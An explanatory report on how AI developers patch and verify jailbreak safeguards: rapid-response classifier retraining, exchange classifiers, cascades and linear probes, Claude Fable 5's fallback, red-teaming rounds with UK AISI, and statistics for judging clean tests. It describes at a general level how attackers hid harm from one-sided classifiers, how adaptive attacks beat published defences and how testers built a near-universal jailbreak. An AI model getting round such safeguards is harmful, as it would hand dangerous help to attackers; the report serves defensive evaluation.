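If a developer retrains a classifier on a reported jailbreak, the classifier might learn to recognise only that wording. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a better approach, in which a language model summarised how a successful attack worked and then wrote up to 1,000 variations aimed at other forbidden requests. They trained the safeguards on these variations together with harmless conversations.

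The researchers used six published kinds of attack on three language models, each with a classifier that checked the user's input. They compared five ways of using the generated examples:

- writing text patterns that match the attack;
- training the existing classifier further;
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts;
- showing the existing classifier the most similar known attacks each time it checks a prompt;
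- adding a defensive instruction to the user's message.

Training the existing classifier further worked best. With one example of each kind of attack, this training cut the success rate of new attempts by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions, which the classifier hadn't been trained on, by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests barely increased because the team adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep the original rate. Text patterns also did well on the original attacks but much worse on the altered ones, as expected, because they depend on exact wording.

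Most of the improvement came from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues repeated the one real example of each attack instead of generating variations, the retrained classifier still let through 12% of attacks on average, counting both original and altered versions. With 1,000 variations per attack, this fell to about 1.3%.

Rapid response can work only if the developer notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is harder when someone keeps the method private and rarely uses it. Bounties help by giving people a reason to report methods that monitoring would miss. Attackers who know how the retraining works might also design methods that exploit it, which the study didn't test.

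Anthropic tried the approach on about 16,000 prompts from its 2024 bounty. It split them by date, generated variations on the earlier half and tested the retrained classifier on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than a random split, because a real fix also has to work on attacks that people write later. But both halves came from the same bounty, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than attacks by people outside it would.

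The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to train and one to two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. It also wrongly flagged more legitimate science, with false positives on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought adding more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this. If it doesn't, repeated patches could gradually make the model useless to biologists, even if each patch looked acceptable on its own.

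In the same report, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. Whether it can achieve that depends on how fast it fixes each jailbreak. If a fix takes ten days, a new public jailbreak can appear only once every 50 to 100 days without exceeding that limit. If a fix takes one day, one can appear every five to ten days.

The prediction also relies on Anthropic's assumption that a would-be weapon-maker needs weeks or months of help. If so, a fix after one week would interrupt most projects. But an attacker who needs only one answer, as some cyberattackers do, would have it long before the fix arrived. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction and warn against relying on rapid response alone where one harmful answer could do serious damage.

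Newer research has automated more of the process. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update a small classifier it sells. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples and check them. The system keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and only some of the easy ones.

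Sangfor's automated system trains a new classifier on all the data collected so far, including data from earlier threats, so that fixing one attack doesn't undo the fix for another. It releases the new classifier only if the classifier scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false positives, and hasn't dropped more than five points on any earlier threat. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand.

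The old classifier caught 97% of harmful requests framed as role play, but only because it blocked most role-play requests, including 67% of the harmless ones. After retraining, it blocked under 2% of the harmless requests and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. Developers can patch a jailbreak without making the classifier stricter if the training data includes harmless requests that look like the attack.

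Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months, including both jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful content. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models writing the examples were weak in that language, and staff took over. It also handles only single exchanges, so it can't yet learn from attacks that build up over a conversation. Two of the paper's eight authors work at Sangfor, and a third did the research as an intern there. The speeds are plausible, but they don't show that a company could patch a universal biological jailbreak in a day.

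Automatic detection can also miss new threats. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposed a classifier that retrains itself when it meets unusual-looking inputs. Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, but none of the inputs looked unusual enough to trigger an update, so the classifier never learned to block them. Sangfor still has a person confirm every threat, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system misleading examples.

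### Reading both sides of the conversation

Retraining can't fix a classifier that doesn't receive the information it needs to detect the attack. In later tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers, attackers hid the harm from a classifier that read only one side of the exchange. A classifier that checks an answer without the question may be unable to tell what the answer means.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. It checks the prompt first, then the answer in small batches as the model writes it. The team needed no new training method because its existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. Bounty participants found serious weaknesses about half as often per query, but the new design used 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read every answer instead of a smaller one.

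To reduce the compute required, the team built the two-stage cascade, which sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The small classifier screens every exchange and can raise many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check that the user doesn't notice. A classifier that flagged 10% of traffic would be unusable on its own, but it works well as a filter.

The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one. If the larger one uses 1 unit per exchange, checking everything with the small one uses 0.33 units, and sending 10% of traffic to the larger one adds 0.1. The total is 0.43 units, less than half of what the larger classifier would use on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total. Cunningham and colleagues report a bigger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, because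 they also moved to a newer and more efficient model.

The cascade can miss attacks that the larger classifier would catch on its own, because the larger classifier only checks what the small one flags. If the small classifier flags 98% of attacks and the larger one catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. The team therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal tests.

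The first stage accounted for 77% of the computation, so making the second stage more efficient would save little. The team's next design replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example for open models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

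A simple probe raises too many false alarms, so the team changed its training in two ways. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't block an answer. They also changed how much each position in the text counts towards the loss, because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards giving that sentence a 50% probability of harm, even though nothing in it is harmful.

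The new loss multiplies the penalty at each position by a weight, where z is the averaged score at that position:

weight = exp(z) ÷ the sum of exp(z) over all positions

Suppose an answer has three positions with scores of −4, −2 and 3, where a higher score means more likely harm. The weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. Nearly all the penalty depends on the third position, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer also gets a large weight, so training also discourages such errors.

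In the production system, the probe checks all traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe adds almost no compute, so the system uses about 0.055 units per exchange, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. This matches the eightfold saving the team measured.

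One drawback of probes is that they use the activations of a particular model, so each new model needs its own. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, which is a problem for the users the safeguards already inconvenience most.

| Design | Compute, relative to separate input and output classifiers | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
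| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The latest design uses over 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. If the 23.7% overhead of the first Constitutional Classifiers is a fair baseline, the overhead is now under 1% of the compute needed to run the model. This estimate is rough because the classifiers protected different models.

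The fairer comparison shows a reduction in refusals of about a third. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The probe design also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, so its main advantage is that it costs less to run. The lower cost matters for security too, because a company can afford to check all its traffic and add classifiers when it finds new attacks.

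### The safety margin and fallback in Fable 5

The wide safety margin around Claude Fable 5 was meant to protect it against jailbreaks that Anthropic hadn't yet found. If a harmful request scores 0.9, an attacker has to lower the score by just over 0.1 to get under a threshold of 0.8, but by more than 0.4 to get under a threshold of 0.5. The larger reduction probably means disguising the request more heavily or settling for something less harmful.

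Anthropic made the margin tolerable by giving users a fallback. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it and the user gets a notice. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement in its launch announcement that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Up to one session in 20 therefore did, which is much higher than the refusal rates for the weapons classifiers, even allowing for sessions that contain many requests and for the wider range of subjects that Fable 5's classifiers cover.

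For some uses, Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, replaced Fable 5 entirely. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that every test on the ProgramBench benchmark triggered the fallback. Independent testers had trouble establishing how capable Fable 5 was because they were partly measuring Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's response to the Amazon report also looks a little odd because the new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse some of these requests. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the patch did very little to limit what attackers could do, and accepting more false positives mostly helped Anthropic get the model back on the market.

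Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and began to narrow the block later that summer. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The August update led to about 85% fewer biology requests being blocked and sent to a fallback model, which is now Claude Opus 5.

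Starting with a wide margin and narrowing it later was sensible, because a company can then study real use before relaxing the rules, whereas starting with a narrow margin may mean learning about its mistakes from attackers. But the caution limits what the first users can do, and some are still affected. Fable 5 continues to send questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The company plans to give vetted researchers more access instead of opening these subjects to everyone.

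### How OpenAI fixes jailbreaks

OpenAI also checks traffic in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage looks for a subject rather than signs of a jailbreak. For biology, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns the subject, and a second classifier that uses more compute checks the conversations that do. This design should hold up well against new jailbreaks that leave the subject obvious, but every harmless biology question also has to go through the second classifier.

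OpenAI describes fixing its biological safeguards in rounds, with the UK AI Security Institute attacking prototypes, OpenAI strengthening them, and the institute attacking again. OpenAI also turned off some safeguards so the institute could attack individual parts of the system. Testing parts separately helps a developer choose a fix, because an attack that beats only one layer may need a small change to that layer, while one that beats every layer may need a redesign.

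The institute submitted more than a dozen reports, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a secondary summary. Some led to engineering fixes and others to changes in policies or classifiers. The engineering fixes most resemble ordinary software patches. When a jailbreak depends on a bug in the code around the model, as one did in Anthropic's 2024 bounty, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line.

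Working in rounds also means that testers attack the repaired system, so they can look for variants that survived the last fix.

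## How a fix is verified, and what a clean test shows

After retraining a classifier, a developer has to test whether the new version works. The tests that companies and researchers describe, roughly in order of increasing effort, are replaying the reported attack, trying variants of it, running attacks that weren't used to train the classifier, counting the harmless requests that the fix newly blocks, running the classifier silently on live traffic, and asking new people to break it. A fix can pass all of these tests and still fail against the next attacker, so the value of a clean result depends heavily on who did the attacking and for how long.

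### Replaying the attack and its variants

Replaying the reported prompts is easy, but one failure proves little because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the jailbreak originally worked on 30% of tries and the fix did nothing, there would be only a 3% chance of ten failures in a row. If it originally worked on 5% of tries, that chance would be 60%, and the developer would need about 70 straight failures to be as confident that the fix had an effect. Replaying the prompts against the old classifier also helps, since they may have stopped working for another reason, such as a change to the model.

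Replaying the original attack can't show whether the classifier has learned to recognize the method or only the wording. In Peng and colleagues' retraining experiments, altered versions of an attack kept 16 times as large a share of their original success rate as unaltered versions did, so a developer that tested only the known attacks would have greatly overestimated how well the retraining worked.

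A single jailbreak also gives the developer only one chance to see how well its patching process works. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest making several edited versions of it, giving each to a different red teamer and treating each as a separate trial. A red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak can run through the whole list of questions before the next daily patch, while a real weapon-maker could use only a few answers a day. To correct for this, the developer in their example patches after every three successful answers, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

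Variants are a limited test mainly because they all come from one idea. A classifier can block every rewording the developer thinks of and still miss a method that works differently.

### Attacks the classifier has never seen

Held-out attacks are ones the developer has kept out of the training data. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, all by people whose work had never been used to train a classifier. Splitting the data by person is stricter than splitting it at random, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other, and with a random split a classifier could score well by recognising a familiar style.

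Even this careful test made the classifiers look slightly better than they were. The team counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if most of a harmful answer had already appeared, and acknowledged that this might understate the attackers' success. When combining two classifiers, the researchers also chose the weights that worked best on the same attacks they used to report the result. This probably made little difference to their main combination, since equal weights did almost as well.

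Stored attacks can't adapt, which is the bigger problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using strong attackers who adapted to each one. None held up, although most had looked much stronger in their original evaluations. In one comparison, human red teamers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack succeeded in none.

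A collection of old attacks is still useful for checking that a new fix hasn't undone an earlier one. But if a developer keeps adjusting its classifier until it passes the same collection, the classifier will get good at blocking those attacks, not necessarily new ones. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar warning about automated tests and recommend adding regular human red teaming.

### Harmless requests and live traffic

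Developers can estimate false positives from a public collection of ordinary conversations, but the estimate may not hold for their own users. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their designs to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. On real traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The two designs guarded different models, so the rates may differ because their users asked for different things.

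Small samples can also hide a fix's effect. If a fix doubled the refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about five refusals instead of two or three, and nobody could tell whether the fix caused the difference. In a million conversations, the number would rise from about 500 to 1,000.

A shadow deployment provides a sample that large. The new classifier scores live conversations and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues got their 0.05% figure by running their production system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Very few users are trying to build weapons, so nearly all the flags are likely to be false positives.

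A shadow deployment is much worse at measuring missed attacks, because nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained. It also can't show how people react to being blocked, because the classifier never blocks anyone. A blocked biologist might reword a harmless question three times and then give up, and an attacker might use each refusal as a clue.

Developers also have to repeat the attack tests when they make a classifier less strict. After Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it checked that the new version still "generally" triggered on harmful material and on biology research that could be used for good or harm. Testing only harmless requests would have shown the improvement but not any loss of protection.

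### Bringing in new attackers

Human testers are expensive, but they can look for weaknesses the developer didn't think of, including bugs in the software around the classifier. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence, for example through a bug bounty, or review what the developer has gathered.

Outsiders also have less reason to go easy on the system. Clymer and colleagues point out that red teamers who own shares in the developer might not want to delay a launch, and that contractors on a flat wage can get bored and stop looking for new attacks. They propose paying contractors a bonus for breaking the safeguards and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. Bounty participants already have an incentive to break the safeguards because they earn money only if they succeed, though the low odds may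 lead them to quit early.

The testers should also have at least the resources of a real attacker. Clymer and colleagues would let them search the internet for jailbreaks and buy some on black markets, with a budget like that of the attackers they are imitating. Otherwise, the testers might fail to find a jailbreak only because they couldn't buy a method available to criminals.

Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack. A developer can tell them what a correct answer contains, so they know at once when the model has got something wrong. Or it can withhold that information and penalise wrong submissions, which puts them closer to the position of a novice who wastes weeks on bad instructions. A clean result means more when the testers had extra help and still failed.

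### The Fable 5 fix

Anthropic says the new Fable 5 classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it doesn't say how many attempts that figure is based on or how much they differed from the original. It also doesn't mention held-out attacks or a shadow deployment. If it made 1,000 attempts and eight got through, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.6%.

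What a 1% gap means also depends on which attempts get through. If every attempt has the same small chance, an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed eventually, but will have to start again for the next question. The 1% might instead consist of a few wordings that work every time. An attacker who found one could keep using it, and the overall block rate would still look excellent.

An attacker who succeeds once in 100 tries sets off the classifier about 99 times. If Anthropic suspended an account after ten blocks, the attacker would need about ten accounts for each success. The 1% of attempts that get through are therefore much less worrying if monitoring works well, which is a reason to test the whole system as well as the classifier.

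Anthropic gives no figure for how many more harmless coding requests the fix blocks, and these mistaken blocks are unusually hard to separate from the correct ones. Amazon's technique relied on asking the model to repair code, which Anthropic counts as benign when the flaws are simple or already known. Some of the blocks counted as successes in the 99% may therefore involve requests very similar to those from ordinary programmers, which Anthropic would consider a mistake to block.

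Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise a known technique, so blocking over 99% of attempts that use it is very weak evidence that the classifier will block the next one. Other testers had already made progress with a different technique. On 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in a post that his team had developed a jailbreak in only a few hours that got malicious answers to single questions (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In two more days, they extended it so that it sometimes worked for several steps of a cyberattack in which the model used tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's post about the fix gives no block rate for AISI's method.

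According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the fix, so we can't judge from its verdict how much the new classifier improved them. CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own report. A short statement of what it attacked, for how long and how often it succeeded would be much more useful than the verdict alone.

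### Comparing designs by discovery rate

A company can also check whether a redesigned safeguard is harder to break than the old one. Some of Anthropic's bounties involved far more testing than others, so Cunningham and colleagues divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries participants sent. The rates below use their counts, and the 95% confidence intervals assume that discoveries happen independently at a constant rate.

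| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate question and answer checks | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Combined check | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage check | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Participants found vulnerabilities in the combined check at less than half the rate they did in the separate checks. This looks like a large improvement, but chance could easily explain it. Participants found 15 vulnerabilities in the two designs together, and sent 24.5% of their queries to the combined check. If the designs were equally strong, each vulnerability would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the combined check, so we would expect about 3.7 there. The chance of two or fewer is:

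0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

If the redesign had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about a quarter of the time (one-sided exact test). The data are compatible with the old design being anywhere from half as easy to 19 times as easy to break as the new one.

More testing would have helped, but perhaps not enough to make the difference statistically significant. If the combined check had also received 695,000 queries and the rate had stayed the same, participants would have found about six vulnerabilities. Comparing 13 with six gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

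The evidence for the broader change in approach is somewhat better. All three later designs read the question and answer together, and they had eight vulnerabilities in total across 993,000 queries. Comparing that with the older design gives a p-value of about 0.045. But choosing to pool the results after seeing them makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The calculation also treats the vulnerabilities as independent, though one skilled participant may have found several.

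Queries are an imperfect measure of effort too. Participants attacking the two earlier designs used API credits, while those attacking the two later ones had free access. People tend to send more queries per idea when queries are free, which lowers the rate even if the safeguards are no better. Anthropic also changed half the questions, provided sample grading rubrics and raised the top reward, and some of these changes probably made the later participants more effective.

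To exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes, the team counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of theirs refused. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, so it could push more participants above 5% and add their queries to the total. The discovery rate would then fall partly because of the counting rule.

Cunningham and colleagues had good technical reasons to expect the later designs to be stronger, and they may well be right. But their data can't show how much stronger they are, and the ranking of the three later designs is close to meaningless.

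### What finding nothing proves

Participants spent about 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's production system without finding a universal jailbreak. Statisticians use the rule of three for results like this. If something doesn't happen in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

The rule assumes that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, so the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). When rT is 3, that chance is about 5% (e⁻³ ≈ 0.0498). For 1,700 hours of testing, this gives a rate of 3/1,700, or about one jailbreak per 567 hours. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely.

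A limit of one per 567 hours is a fairly weak guarantee, because ten people working 40 hours a week would put in that much time in about a week and a half. A company would need 30,000 hours of clean testing to lower the limit to one per 10,000 hours, and that testing would cost $1.5 million at $50 an hour. But the limit is the worst case consistent with the data, and the true rate could be far lower.

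The calculation counts all hours equally, even though testers differ in skill. Suppose only a tenth of the 1,700 hours, or 170, came from people with a realistic chance of breaking the system. The limit for them is then one jailbreak per 57 hours. The other 1,530 hours make the test sound more thorough but add almost nothing to what we know about skilled attackers.

A clean test is also weaker evidence when its hours are split among many people who each stop early. The testers' tools matter too, as the outside experts showed when they broke the two-stage design.

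Before Fable 5 launched, bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which put the upper limit on their rate of discovery at about one per 333 hours. AISI had not found one by launch day either, but it had got much of the way in a few hours and two further days of dedicated testing. The bounty result was good evidence of how often people like its participants would succeed, but poor evidence of how AISI's team would do. A developer reporting such a result should therefore describe the testers' experience and tools as well as the number of hours.

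### From hours of testing to a safety case

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For a weak model, a developer can simply argue that the model doesn't know enough to be dangerous. Once that stops being true, the developer has to argue that the model's safeguards are good enough, and bounty results become part of the argument.

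Clymer and colleagues propose that experts write a representative list of harmful requests, which red teamers would then try to get answered. The developer would record how many requests each red teamer had completed after each hour, so partial successes would count even if nobody found a universal jailbreak. A separate team would measure how much time a real attacker would lose to account bans, and the developer would add that to the red teamers' time.

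The resulting estimate of how long it takes to get past the safeguards goes into a model of risk:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, *a* is the expected number of people who attempt an attack each year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *f(t)* describes how many hours people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after *t* hours. Safeguards reduce the risk by using up some of those hours. If an attack would take 400 hours with an unguarded model and getting past the safeguards takes another 200, an attacker needs 600 hours to reach the same chance of success.

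The table uses invented numbers for 100 attempts a year. In this example, getting past the safeguards takes 200 hours at the start, and 400 hours with an unguarded model gives a 1.2% chance of success.

| Situation | Chance of success for 80 people who stop after 200 hours | Chance of success for 20 people who stop after 600 hours | Expected successes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI model | 0% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
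| Unguarded model | 0.5% | 2% | 0.80 |
| Guarded model | 0% | 1.2% | 0.24 |

The model adds 0.22 expected successes a year with safeguards and 0.78 without them. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can use, the 200 hours fall to almost nothing and the risk returns to that of a model without safeguards.

After 1,700 clean hours, a developer using the rule of three still can't rule out a rate of one universal jailbreak per 567 hours. At that rate, someone as capable as the average participant has a 30% chance of finding one within 200 hours, so the developer shouldn't assume that nobody in the group of 80 would get through.

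Testing also has to continue after release, when many more people start looking for jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests using a bounty to help estimate risk continuously. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer promises to fix a problem or restrict access within a month. When they simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing, risk took three months to cross the danger threshold, so a month was soon enough. But that result depends on the numbers they chose, and they call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

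Like rapid retraining, the approach works better against slow projects, such as building a biological weapon, than against cyberattacks that need only one answer. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that happen too quickly for a developer to respond. For those harms, a developer would need stronger evidence before release.

### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 without waiting for a clean test, after AISI had broken its cyber safeguards in every round. OpenAI aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and difficult to find, but this is hard to check unless it states how many hours finding one should take and describes the attacker. AISI recommends that developers set their requirements before gathering evidence, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever they found was good enough.

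The US government made Fable 5's return conditional. According to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. This makes sense because a safeguard can become weaker in practice without any change to the model when someone publishes a new way around it. But Lutnick didn't specify in his letter, as reported, what sort of jailbreak would count as a change in circumstances.

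Anthropic has promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks so that others can test them. An executive order signed in June 2026 also set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days. Ten full-time testers could work about 1,700 hours in that time. If they found nothing, the rule of three would again give an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 567 hours. That result would be considerably more informative than the same number from a bounty, because the hours would be expert work.
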